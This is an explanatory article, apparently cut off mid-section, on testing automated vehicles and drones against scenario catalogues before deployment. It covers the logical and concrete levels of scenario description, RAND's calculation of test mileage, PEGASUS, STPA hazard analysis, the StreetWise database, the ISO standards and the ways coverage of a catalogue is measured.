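# Testing autonomous systems against scenario catalogues before deployment

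## What is a scenario catalogue, and why not simply count test miles?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a vehicle, aircraft, vessel or robot. Self-driving cars are the best documented case. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is active.

No ADS on sale drives everywhere. Each system's developer sets an operational design domain (ODD), which is the road types, speeds, weather and traffic in which the system has to work. *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions* (Hungar, 2018) briefly describes the ODD of a "highway pilot" as a passenger car on a highway or similarly equipped road, at up to 130 km/h, in ordinary weather. This excludes city streets but leaves heavy rain unclear, so someone has to define "ordinary" before anyone can test the system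 against the ODD.

A scenario describes how a situation unfolds over time, including the surroundings, the other actors and what they do. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, repeat a distinction from earlier work between a scene, which is a snapshot, and a scenario, which is a sequence of scenes with actions and goals. For example, a scenario in which a car moves over from the next lane might begin with a scene where the car is still in that lane.

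A scenario catalogue, often called a "database" or "library", is an organised collection of scenarios for testing. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) lists SafetyPool, StreetWise, ADScene and scenario.center as examples. The entries describe traffic, not the technology of any particular automated driving system, so different manufacturers can use the same ones. Developers use the test results as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

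### From a sentence to a runnable test

People at different stages of safety work need incompatible things from a scenario. Experts looking for hazards want plain language they can discuss. Engineers writing requirements want measurable quantities with ranges, and a simulator needs exactly one value for each quantity, in a form that a machine can read and rerun. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) therefore proposed three levels of description, called functional, logical and concrete. Its worked example is a car following a truck round a bend. A cut-in, where another car moves into the space ahead of the automated vehicle, illustrates the same three levels and is more dangerous.

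The functional scenario is a sentence: "On a straight three-lane motorway, a car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the automated vehicle." Its terms should come from a fixed vocabulary, so an engineer can swap "straight" for "curved" or "car" for "truck" and get a new scenario that everyone reads the same way.

To make the logical scenario, the engineer replaces the terms with parameters and gives each one a range. Menzel and colleagues also allow probability distributions over the ranges and conditions that relate parameters to each other (for example, an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes). Choosing one value from every range gives a concrete scenario. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a real catalogue.

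| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated vehicle at the start | 80–130 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60–130 km/h | 85 km/h |
| Gap when the other car crosses the lane marking | 5–60 m | 20 m |
| Time the other car takes to change lanes | 2–7 s | 3 s |
| Braking by the other car afterwards | 0–6 m/s² | none |

The concrete scenario fixes the starting conditions and the other car's movements, but leaves open the automated vehicle's response, which is what is being tested. Here the automated vehicle closes on the other car at 25 km/h, or about 6.9 metres per second, and would hit it after 2.9 seconds if neither driver nor software did anything. If the automated vehicle takes one second to react, it then needs to brake at about 1.8 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice.

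If the gap is only 8 metres and everything else stays the same, about one metre remains after the one-second delay. Avoiding contact by braking alone would then take roughly 23 m/s², more than twice what a road car can manage on dry asphalt. With a reaction time of half a second, the required braking falls to about 5.3 m/s², which is hard but possible. The same functional sentence therefore covers a trivial case, an impossible case and a range in between where the outcome depends on how good the system is. A report that a vehicle "passed the cut-in scenario" means very little unless the reader knows which values the testers used.

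There are also many combinations of values to run. Ten settings for each of five parameters give 100,000 concrete scenarios, and continuous ranges give an unlimited number. A concrete scenario becomes a test case only when the tester adds the expected behaviour and the test equipment. Menzel and colleagues list what ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, requires for every test case: an identifier, a reference to the item under verification, preconditions, environmental conditions, input data over time, and the expected behaviour with its acceptable variations.

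The terminology has kept changing, and *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a fourth level, "abstract", between the functional and the logical. At this level, the engineer states relations in a formal language (car 1 starts 10 to 20 metres behind car 2 in the same lane and finishes ahead of it), and software finds movements that satisfy them. The paper's tool then checks each simulation it has produced against the original description, because a simulation generated as an overtake can easily fail to contain one. The three older levels are enough for most purposes.

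### What miles can prove

All this is laborious, and a more obvious way to find out whether a car drives safely is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American policy institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far it would have to be driven.

Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the probability of a mile without one. If every mile carries the same risk, the probability of n miles in a row without a death is Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no worse than F, the fleet has to complete enough miles that 1 − Rⁿ = C, which gives

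n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

In 2013, the benchmark year in the report, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For 95% confidence, the required distance is ln(0.05) divided by ln(R), or about −3.0 divided by −1.09 × 10⁻⁸. That comes to 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

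Even a fleet safer than human drivers can fail this test. By the same formula, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance would be about 22% for a fleet twice as safe and about 74% for one ten times as safe. If one person dies, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars, to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

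Less serious events are more common, so they need fewer test miles. The zero-failure calculation gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, which a developer can drive in a few months. Mileage can therefore provide good evidence about ordinary collisions, but too little about deaths. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, with 11 crashes. According to Kalra and Paddock, that was too few miles to compare them with human drivers on injuries or fatalities.

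Fleets have grown since. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. On RAND's assumption of round-the-clock driving, that many cars would cover 275 million miles in about eight weeks, but 11 billion miles would still take more than six years. The vehicles also belong to different companies running different systems, so nobody can simply pool their miles. And they are already carrying passengers, which means mileage on that scale becomes available only after the decision to deploy that it was meant to inform.

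Software updates make the problem worse because the formula assumes that the same vehicle drove every mile. If a developer rewrites the software that predicts other drivers' movements after 200 million miles, those miles show how the previous version drove. They may still be relevant, but only if there is a good argument, based on more than the mileage, that the change did not increase the risk. Kalra and Paddock noted that it would take many millions of miles to verify a change in performance statistically, but developers update their systems far more often than that.

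One objection to the RAND calculation is that it considers only the miles driven and assumes no prior knowledge of the vehicle's safety. In December 2025, a contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, called this unrealistic because nobody develops a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it reaches the road. The contributor would instead ask how much the driving adds to that confidence, and their group has since extended the reasoning to changes in the car or its use. This seems right, but it gives little support for relying on mileage. The contributor concedes in the same message that strong claims are still hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on what one could justify beforehand, so the safety case still depends largely on evidence from before deployment.

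### How PEGASUS answered the problem

Test kilometres were good enough for ordinary driver-assistance systems because a human driver was there to step in. Without that driver, the system has to handle everything the driver used to. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, a developer would then have to drive billions of kilometres to prove that an automated vehicle is safer than a human-driven one, a problem the German research literature calls the "approval trap".

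The German project PEGASUS tried to solve this problem, with funding from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. *PEGASUS-Schlussbericht*, the final report by the supplier Bosch on its part in the project, describes the aim as establishing generally accepted quality criteria, methods, tools and scenarios for highly automated driving. The project worked on a single example, a highway pilot at Level 3 of the scale defined by the engineering society SAE. At this level, the car drives itself in certain conditions but may prompt the human to take over.

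In slides from 2018, Thomas Form described the PEGASUS project's central question as how safe is safe enough, and how to verify that a vehicle consistently performs to that level. The method begins with recorded traffic data, which engineers convert to a common format and sort into logical scenarios, each with a parameter space. Testers then run concrete cases in simulation, on a proving ground and on real roads. To keep the descriptions consistent, PEGASUS used a model with six layers, from road geometry to weather. Göhner, Löcklin and Weyrich, in *Vorgehensweisen zum systematischen Testen auf Basis der PEGASUS Methode*, divide the method into five main steps, the last of which produces a safety argument. Form's diagram labels the output only a "contribution" to a safety statement.

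Counting test miles estimates a rate, such as deaths per mile, from a random sample of traffic, in which a mile of empty motorway counts as much as a mile with a near miss. Scenario-based testers instead select the near misses, vary them deliberately, and can repeat them all overnight on the next software version. However, their results do not directly give deaths per mile. To estimate that, they also need to know how often each scenario occurs in real traffic, which Op den Camp and de Gelder would take from data that vehicles upload continuously as they drive.

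The original case was narrow. Motorways have no oncoming traffic, no junctions and few pedestrians, and the highway pilot had a human to fall back on. A robotaxi in a city centre has none of these advantages. The international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation still covers only limited-access highways and leaves out misuse, human-machine interaction and cybersecurity, according to the scope published by the British standards body BSI.

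### Where the results enter a safety case

A safety case has claims, arguments that connect each claim to something more specific, and evidence at the bottom. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules for driverless vehicles adopted in June 2026 follow this approach. The illustrative fragment below covers the cut-in. Its top claim adapts a requirement that Op den Camp and de Gelder cite from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

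| Part | Content | Does the catalogue supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Within its ODD, the system causes no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. | No |
| Narrower claim | This holds when another car cuts in on a motorway. | It supplies the scenario |
| Argument | Traffic data show which cut-ins are foreseeable. The performance of a competent, careful human driver shows which collisions are preventable. The system avoids a collision in every tested case that meets both conditions. | It supplies the data on what is foreseeable |
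| Evidence A | The test matrix: every concrete cut-in, with the software version, the result and a pass or fail. | **Yes: the catalogue results enter here** |
| Evidence B | A record of how the testers selected those cases and how much of the ODD they cover. | Yes |
| Evidence C | Comparisons of the simulator with track and road measurements. | No |

Whether a collision counts against the system depends largely on how "preventable" is defined. In the cut-in with an 8-metre gap, the same collision counts if a competent driver is assumed to react in half a second, but not if the driver is assumed to need a full second. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the question of which collisions a safe and competent human could prevent an important research topic, so a developer writing this argument today has to choose a driver model and defend it.

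A minimum following distance is a number, so each case in the test matrix can be checked against it. Regulation 157 also requires the system to "aim to" keep the vehicle stable in its lane to avoid confusing other road users, but it sets no metric for this. For such requirements, Op den Camp and de Gelder expect manufacturers to show how the system responds in the relevant scenarios and how they judged the responses, so that the authority can read the test reports and make spot checks.

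Even if the vehicle passes every test in Evidence A, the results support the claim only if the catalogue covers enough of what the vehicle will meet. If the catalogue omits a cut-in by a motorcycle towing a trailer, for example, the tests can't reveal that the vehicle handles it badly. Menzel and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the standard ways of picking values from a range came with no method for determining meaningful coverage, and they doubted that anyone could write a complete set of requirements for the higher levels of automation. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite" and think that only shared databases can come close to covering them.

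The simulator also has to be credible, since it produces most of the rows. In a PEGASUS poster, Groh, Wagner and colleagues point out that nobody can drive the full volume of tests on real roads or validate a simulation as a whole. They therefore ran selected scenarios both on real roads and in simulation, and used the simulator to generate variations only around cases where the two had been cross-checked. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't settle how far a variation may stray from a checked case. The UN rules now require test environments, including virtual tools, to meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

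Finally, someone other than the developer has to be able to check the record. Op den Camp and de Gelder want the safety case to document the scenario database, the tools for selecting and generating tests, the sampling methods, the track equipment, and every model in the simulation, and the validation of each. Without this documentation, an outsider who sees 100,000 passed cut-in tests cannot tell whether the gaps were mostly 8 metres or mostly 50.

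## How is a catalogue built and tied to the risks of a mission?

An engineer might include an 8-metre gap in a cut-in test because a hazard analysis showed that the software could react too late to a car that appears so close, or because recorded traffic shows that drivers cut in at that distance. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the first kind of entry knowledge-based and the second data-driven. One database can hold both, but the two methods miss different things, so it matters which one produced an entry.

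### Starting from hazards

Traditional failure analysis examines what happens when each part of a system breaks, one part at a time. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) provides the standard instructions for STPA.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an uncrewed aircraft coming in to land with little fuel left. Its software measures a large sideslip at altitude, treats this as a sign of strong crosswind at the landing site, and aborts. The remote operator could force a landing but doesn't, because the operator has a ground report that the crosswind is acceptable and gets no warning that the aircraft is about to abort. The aircraft climbs away with almost no fuel, even though no component has failed.

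*Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System* (Khastgir, 2021) applies the four steps of STPA to a low-speed driverless shuttle, then adds a fifth that turns the analysis into tests.

In step 1, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Khastgir's list of losses includes collisions, serious injuries, journeys that take too long and journeys that never finish. If the list left out the last two, a shuttle that stayed in its depot would pass every test. One hazard is that the shuttle does not keep a safe distance from nearby objects.

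In step 2, they draw the control structure, a diagram showing which parts of the system command which others and what information comes back. The shuttle's diagram includes a path planner that commands braking. Khastgir's analysis covers 12 such commands, called control actions.

Step 3 is to find the ways each command could be unsafe. The shuttle might fail to give the command, give it when it shouldn't, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Checking 12 commands for these four possibilities makes 48 questions, some with several answers, and Khastgir arrived at 70 unsafe control actions. In one, the planner does not brake when it has a valid path, the shuttle is moving and there is an obstacle in front.

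In step 4, analysts work out why each unsafe control action might happen. They check it against four kinds of cause, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains. Broadly, the controller may decide badly, it may have bad information, its command may not get through, or the vehicle may not respond to the command as expected. For the shuttle, this gives 280 combinations of action and cause to check.

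In Khastgir's example of bad information, the planner's model of the road is missing an obstacle because the obstacle detector has not reported it. The detector has not reported it because the data from all the sensors arrive late. If only one sensor were late, its data would differ from the others' and the software could detect the problem. When all of them are late together, their data match, so the software's estimate of its own error stays low.

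The wording of the analysis now provides most of a logical scenario. Khastgir identifies the parameters in the table below, but the ranges are illustrative.

| Phrase in the analysis | What it becomes | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|
| "the shuttle is moving" | Speed | 5–25 km/h |
| "there is an obstacle in front" | Position of the obstacle | 5–40 m ahead |
| "sensor data arrive late" | Length of the delay | 0–1 s |
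| "all the sensors" | Which sensors are late | One, several or all |
| "does not brake", reversed | Pass criterion | The shuttle brakes in time to avoid the obstacle |

The engineer takes the road layout and the other actors from a library that matches the operational design domain (ODD), then picks parameter values as for any other logical scenario. At 20 km/h, a half-second delay in its data leaves the shuttle 2.8 metres closer to the obstacle than the data show. Khastgir derived 250 parameters and more than 3,000 scenarios from the 70 unsafe control actions.

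The sensor delay would probably never have come from recorded traffic, because it is a fault inside the shuttle. That also makes this part of the scenario hard to share. Another manufacturer can reuse the moving vehicle and the obstacle, but its own sensors and software may fail differently.

### STPA before a flight test

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes STPA among its methods and describes how a test team used it on an aircraft that a neural network was to fly. Bowers and Thomas, who carried out the study, identify the aircraft as an XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft in the largest US military size class. It first flew under the network's control in July 2023.

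The developers had trained the network in simulation by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It received data on the aircraft, its safety limits and nearby objects, and set the roll rate, the throttle and how hard the aircraft pulled up. A separate programme had developed the aircraft.

The team already had several safeguards. The aircraft's computer capped commands at a set maximum and switched the network off if speed or altitude went outside the limits. The network could also disable itself, and the remote pilot could disable it at any time. The team had completed the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews before it began STPA, which took 11 days over three sessions, including training. The analysts treated the network as a black box that might do anything at any moment, and examined whether the safeguards would be sufficient.

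They found that the command limiter checked each command separately, so it would let through a roll command and a pull-up command that were each within limits but dangerous together. It also ignored earlier commands, so the network could swing the controls back and forth harder and harder. Testing one command at a time would not have found the dangerous combinations, so the matching logical scenario has to vary roll and pull-up together. It also needs a parameter for how quickly the commands reverse.

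Other findings concerned the remote pilot, who had no direct indication of what the network was doing. "Autonomy mode" did not always mean that the network was in control. According to the abstract reproduced in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, confusion over who was flying could have been catastrophic. Even the automatic manoeuvre for handing the aircraft back safely to a human introduced new risks.

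According to the Department of Defense, the team found 50 further safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. That is a lot for 11 days' work, especially after the mandatory reviews. But there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 50 issues another experienced team would have found in the same time with a different method. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so this isn't an independent evaluation. Because the system's design could no longer change, the team had to handle some problems with what Bowers and Thomas call "band-aids". They recommend using STPA during design instead.

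The Department of Defense lists two limitations of the method. The quality of its results varies widely with the analysts' expertise, and it doesn't directly give the probability or severity of anything it finds. The first problem comes partly from omissions. If a control link is missing from the diagram in step 2, analysts won't identify unsafe control actions for that link in step 3 or build scenarios from them afterwards. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing the scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. The lack of probabilities is harder to fix within STPA. The developer can't tell from the analysis whether all the shuttle's sensors will be late together once a day or once in the fleet's lifetime.

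### Starting from recorded driving

The data-driven approach starts with how often events occur. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes how TNO, a Dutch research organisation, built its StreetWise database this way.

StreetWise uses data from a car that drives in ordinary traffic with cameras, radar and satellite positioning. The data is a list of the objects around the car, with the type, position, speed and heading of each one over time. This list takes up about a hundredth of the space of the raw images, which StreetWise doesn't use, and depends less on the make of sensor. Matching the car's position to a map adds the lanes, junctions and speed limits. Cameras on drones or at the roadside can supply similar data, and analysts can then treat each vehicle they record as the one under test.

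Software next divides the recording into activities, such as "changing lane" or "decelerating", and looks for combinations that make up a scenario. For a cut-in, it looks for another vehicle that changes lane and ends up in front of the recording car. It fits simple curves to the movements and stores their parameters, such as the speed of the other car and the gap it left. Each scenario also gets tags, so a user can search for all lane changes or only those to the left.

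Once the software has collected enough cut-ins, analysts can estimate how the parameters are distributed, including which gaps are common and which are rare. They can also calculate exposure, the number of cut-ins per hour of driving. The remaining steps are to generate test scenarios from these statistics, run and evaluate them, and keep collecting data after deployment so that the database reflects changes in traffic.

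Exposure gives engineers a way to set the ranges in a logical scenario. To define which collisions are "foreseeable" under UN Regulation 157, de Gelder and colleagues choose a rate ε, in events per hour, and make the tested range wide enough that cases outside it occur no more often than that. If E is the exposure and p is the share of cut-ins inside the range, then

E × (1 − p) = ε.

Suppose there are two cut-ins an hour and the authority accepts one case outside the range every 10,000 hours. Then 1 − p is 0.0001 divided by 2, or 0.00005, so the range has to include all but one in 20,000 cut-ins. At this rate, sixty hours of recording, the most that de Gelder and colleagues use in an example with adaptive cruise control, would contain only about 120 cut-ins. The developer has therefore almost certainly never recorded a cut-in at the edge of the required range and must estimate that edge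 from the cut-ins it has recorded.

De Gelder and colleagues offer two ways to do this. Kernel density estimation fits a smooth curve to all the observations. Extreme value theory fits a separate curve to the values beyond some threshold, which makes better use of the unusual cases. Either way, the estimate for the most dangerous end of the range depends on the shape of a curve where there are few or no observations.

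Recordings also leave out whatever the sensors couldn't detect. A forward-looking sensor set with a narrow field of view misses road users crossing from the side, and therefore the scenarios involving them. The object list no longer contains the glare or reflections that might confuse another car's camera. De Gelder and colleagues say StreetWise concentrates on testing a vehicle's control and decision logic. New kinds of vehicle and new driver habits enter the database only after they appear on the road.

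Accident records fill some of these gaps because every record describes a situation that went wrong. *Analyzing Real-world Accidents for Test Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, by Esenturk, Khastgir and colleagues, contrasts safety analysis, which finds hazards within the system, with accident records, which reveal outside factors that can lead to hazards. But most of the drivers in those records were human, so the records contain few of the mistakes that only a computer would make. They also include crashes that may be easy for a computer to avoid, such as one caused by a driver looking at a phone.

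The obvious solution is to combine the routes. In De Gelder and colleagues' approach, analysts can take a scenario from recorded traffic and add a triggering condition, meaning something that causes the system to behave dangerously, such as low sun behind a car that is cutting in. If the combination is too rare to measure, experts can help estimate its exposure. This is reasonable, but the rarest and perhaps most dangerous entries may then have the least data behind them. A catalogue should therefore show which exposures analysts measured and which they estimated.

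### What do 250,000 scenarios amount to?

Safety Pool is one of the largest catalogues. Khastgir presented it in 2021 as a database of "1000s of scenarios" matched to descriptions of the ODD, and it is now usually reported to hold 250,000. StreetWise is more of a statistical description of traffic, in which everyday driving is as important as near misses. Its users select tags and parameter ranges, and can download either finished test scenarios or the underlying distributions.

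France has its own database, ADScene. The French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM) has also published guidance, *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), on how driving scenarios contribute to the different parts of a safety demonstration.

Such databases may count different things, so their sizes may not be comparable. The cut-in sentence described earlier gives 100,000 concrete scenarios, so three such sentences would be more than enough to reach 250,000. The same total could also come from 250,000 separate situations recorded on the road, or from anything in between.

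Recorded scenarios can also overlap. De Gelder and colleagues describe a vehicle overtaking a car as both enter a tunnel. They count five scenarios in these few seconds: the vehicle pulls out from behind the car, it overtakes, it cuts in ahead, the gap between the two then widens, and the car drives through a tunnel throughout. This overlap is useful for searching, because someone testing tunnels and someone testing cut-ins can both find the event, but it makes the total number of scenarios a poor guide to how much driving was recorded.

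A large number of scenarios gives a tester plenty of material to select from. To judge whether the selection is good, a buyer or regulator would need to know how many functional scenarios there are, the ranges of their parameters, where they came from and how often they occur. It is harder to judge whether the whole set is complete, and counting scenarios cannot establish that.

Each scenario database has its own structure and format, often for a particular region or purpose. The European project SUNRISE therefore developed a shared interface for searching several databases at once. According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, its successor SYNERGIES is adding measures of how representative the selected scenarios are, and tools that record a search in enough detail to reconstruct it later.

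### Standards and file formats

Two international standards cover the steps from a catalogue entry to a test. ISO 34502, the motorway standard mentioned earlier, describes the overall process of evaluating safety during development, according to BSI. ISO 34505, which BSI published as *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases.

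ISO 34505 requires a test case to have an objective, steps and a test platform, such as a simulator or a proving ground, among other things, as well as the identifier, inputs and expected result that ISO 26262 also requires. The standard also covers how to rank tests, for example by a scenario's frequency, criticality or complexity, and how to check how well they cover the requirements. According to BSI, it applies to systems at Level 3 and above, so it excludes driver assistance that a human has to supervise.

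The simulator needs the scenario in a file it can read. The most widely used formats come from ASAM, an association that sets standards for automotive development tools. OpenSCENARIO XML suits concrete scenarios because each file lists what each road user does and when, for example that the other car starts to change lane when the gap reaches 20 metres. OpenSCENARIO DSL is a language for more general descriptions, such as those at the "abstract" level mentioned earlier. The road usually comes from a separate file in another ASAM format, OpenDRIVE.

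Safety experts and regulators can't easily check this kind of file by reading it. In *Scenario Description Language for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Khastgir and Jennings therefore designed a language with two levels of abstraction, a simpler one for people and a more detailed one for simulation. A common format lets developers move a scenario between tools, but two simulators may still produce different results from the same file.

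### One row for a delivery drone

Safety engineers call the links from a test result back to the harm the test is meant to prevent traceability. The example below applies Khastgir's pattern to a drone that loses satellite positioning, such as GPS, while delivering a parcel near people. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A person on the ground dies or suffers a serious injury. |
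| Hazard | The drone comes within 5 m of a person while it has no reliable position. |
| Unsafe control action | The flight controller keeps flying towards the delivery point after satellite positioning has failed. |
| Requirement | The drone detects the failure within 2 s, brakes to a hover and stays at least 5 m from everyone. |
| Logical scenario | A drone approaching a garden with people in it loses satellite positioning. The signal returns 10 s after the drone has stopped. |
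| Parameters | Speed when the signal fails: 2–8 m/s. Distance to the nearest person: 30–60 m. Wind: 0–8 m/s. Type of failure: sudden or gradual. |
| Acceptance criterion | The drone stays at least 5 m from the person in every concrete scenario. |
| Result | Sudden failure: closest distance 9 m, **pass**. Gradual failure: closest distance 1 m, **fail**. |

Both results are for a drone flying at 8 m/s towards a person 30 metres away. When the signal fails suddenly, the drone takes one second to detect the failure and flies 8 metres in that time. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 8 metres. Without a position the drone can't correct for the wind, which pushes it 5 metres further before the signal returns. In total, the drone moves 21 of the 30 metres towards the person.

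A gradual failure is harder to detect because the position is only slightly wrong at first. The drone takes two seconds to detect it and flies 16 metres instead of 8, so it ends up one metre from the person.

In both cases, the drone detected the failure within the two seconds the requirement allows, so the software did what was specified. The mistake is in the requirement, because two seconds is too long at this speed and distance. The engineers could require detection within 1.5 seconds, which leaves exactly 5 metres, or make the drone slow down near people. At 6 m/s, it would stay 8.5 metres away even with the two-second delay. Without the link from result to requirement, someone might have spent weeks looking for a bug in the flight software.

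Engineers can also follow the links in the other direction. If they change the two-second limit, they can find and rerun every test that depended on it. They can also see whether any hazard has no test, which is difficult in a catalogue that lists only scenarios and results.

The row does not show how often the drone will lose its signal near people, and the hazard analysis can't supply that figure. The operator has to get it through the data-driven route, using flight records from the places where it delivers. The records need to be local because tall buildings block satellite signals and a suburb may have few of them.

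### How companies assemble their scenarios

Published methods tend to look tidier than everyday engineering. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company, in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. Five of the companies make vehicles. The researchers spoke to each person for about an hour and grouped what they heard into themes.

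The sample is small, and seven of the nine people came through the researchers' own contacts. None was based in the United States, where some of the largest robotaxi fleets operate. Song and colleagues also relied on what people told them and did not inspect the companies' tests. The study is therefore good evidence that certain problems exist, but it can't show how common they are.

The interviewees generally start from the function they want to test. Parking, for example, needs different scenarios, test environments and pass criteria from motorway driving. They take scenarios from standards and regulations, expert knowledge, recorded driving and software that generates new ones. Some replay recorded drives, or reconstruct and extend them. One interviewee described continuously adding scenarios to the collection and sorting them by environment and driving conditions.

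Song and colleagues identify 13 challenges, which they group under scenarios, the match between simulation and the deployed vehicle, running tests, and deciding whether a system is safe enough. On scenarios, interviewees worried about rare, unanticipated situations and said that existing databases may not reflect the variety of real traffic. One warned that software that searches for critical scenarios can produce unrealistic ones. Adding generated scenarios can therefore make a catalogue larger without making it more useful.

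Some practical problems also affect what gets into a catalogue. One interviewee described critical failures that happen only occasionally and that the team can't reproduce under the same conditions. Such failures are hard to turn into logical scenarios because nobody knows which parameters caused them. Another interviewee had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions, partly because of restrictions on sending data across borders. A developer in that position may have the least data from unfamiliar regions. Teams also sometimes accept known gaps because time and equipment are limited.

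Song and colleagues suggest recording the source, ODD, criticality, realism, expected behaviour and purpose of each scenario where possible. This would cover much of what is in the drone example, and adding a reference to the hazard would cover the rest. Song and colleagues have not yet tried their proposed process in an industrial project. The interviewees had several ideas for enlarging their collections, but none reported an established method for deciding when a collection was large enough or its scenarios realistic enough. Two said they rely partly on experience where the boundary is unclear.

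## How much of the operating world does a catalogue cover?

Coverage is a percentage of a list, and people can draw up that list differently. For example, a highway pilot's declared operational design domain (ODD) might be motorways in dry weather or rain, by day or night. If the catalogue has no scenarios with rain at night, it does not cover the ODD. If it has some but the testers never ran them, the tests do not cover the catalogue. If the testers ran everything but the cars encounter standing water after a storm, which the developer never considered, the declared ODD does not match the world the cars drive in. Each gap needs its own measure, and closing one does not close the others.

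*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) repeats two conditions that Alexander, Hawkins and Rae set in 2015 for a useful coverage measure. It must be a percentage, and testers must be able to reach 100% in practice. Kilometres driven and scenarios run don't qualify because neither has an upper limit. The number of failures found doesn't qualify either, because nobody knows how many there are to find. Meeting both conditions requires a finite list of things to cover, and anything its author forgets to include won't lower the score.

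### Values, pairs and combinations

The simplest list consists of the parameters in a logical scenario, with each parameter's range divided into bins. Coverage of one parameter is the number of bins tested divided by the number defined.

Suppose a scenario has ten parameters with five values each. Five tests can cover every value if the first sets every parameter to its lowest value, the second sets every parameter to its second lowest, and so on. Coverage of each parameter is then 100%, although no test combines a low value of one parameter with a high value of another.

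Combinatorial testing sets a higher standard. Testers choose a number t and list every combination of values for every group of t parameters. Their "t-way" coverage is the share of those combinations that appear in at least one test. For k parameters with v values each, the list has

C(k, t) × vᵗ

entries, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters from k. With t = 2, ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the list has 1,125 entries. A single test includes 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. In fact 25 tests are enough only for up to six parameters with five values, and ten parameters need somewhat more.

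| What has to appear in a test | Number on the list | Fewest tests | Score of the five tests above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 50 | 5 | 100% |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | at least 25 | 20% |
| Every group of three values | 15,000 | at least 125 | 4% |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 0.00005% |

Even full coverage of pairs can miss a dangerous case. The cut-in described earlier is dangerous when the automated vehicle drives at 110 km/h, the other car drives at 85 km/h and the gap is 8 metres. Suppose the testers run the automated vehicle at 110 km/h and the other car at 115 km/h with an 8-metre gap, then at 80 and 85 km/h with the same gap, and finally at 110 and 85 km/h with a 50-metre gap. Together, these tests include every pair of values from the dangerous case, but all three are easy. In the first two the other car is faster and pulls away, and in the last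 the automated vehicle has plenty of room to brake.

Testers who choose t = 2 therefore assume that no serious failure needs three particular values at once. Mühlenstädt and Bause say that coverage arguments for automated driving usually treat factors one at a time, or consider interactions between two or three at most. The method also ignores values between the chosen ones. Some combinations are impossible (a car can't overtake a faster one), and testers have to remove them from the list to reach 100% coverage.

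### Full coverage from 1,024 runs

*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) uses a language model to turn hazard descriptions into code for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It tests CARLA's built-in autopilot in situations such as a child running out from between vehicles, and reports 100% coverage of the parameter space.

They defined five parameters for this purpose: the vehicle's speed (7 bins), the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist (5), the angle of approach (8), the initial distance (9) and the time of appearance (6). Their Scenario Coverage Index is the average share of bins tested. Since the runs included every bin of every parameter, the index is

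(7/7 + 5/5 + 8/8 + 9/9 + 6/6) / 5 = 1.

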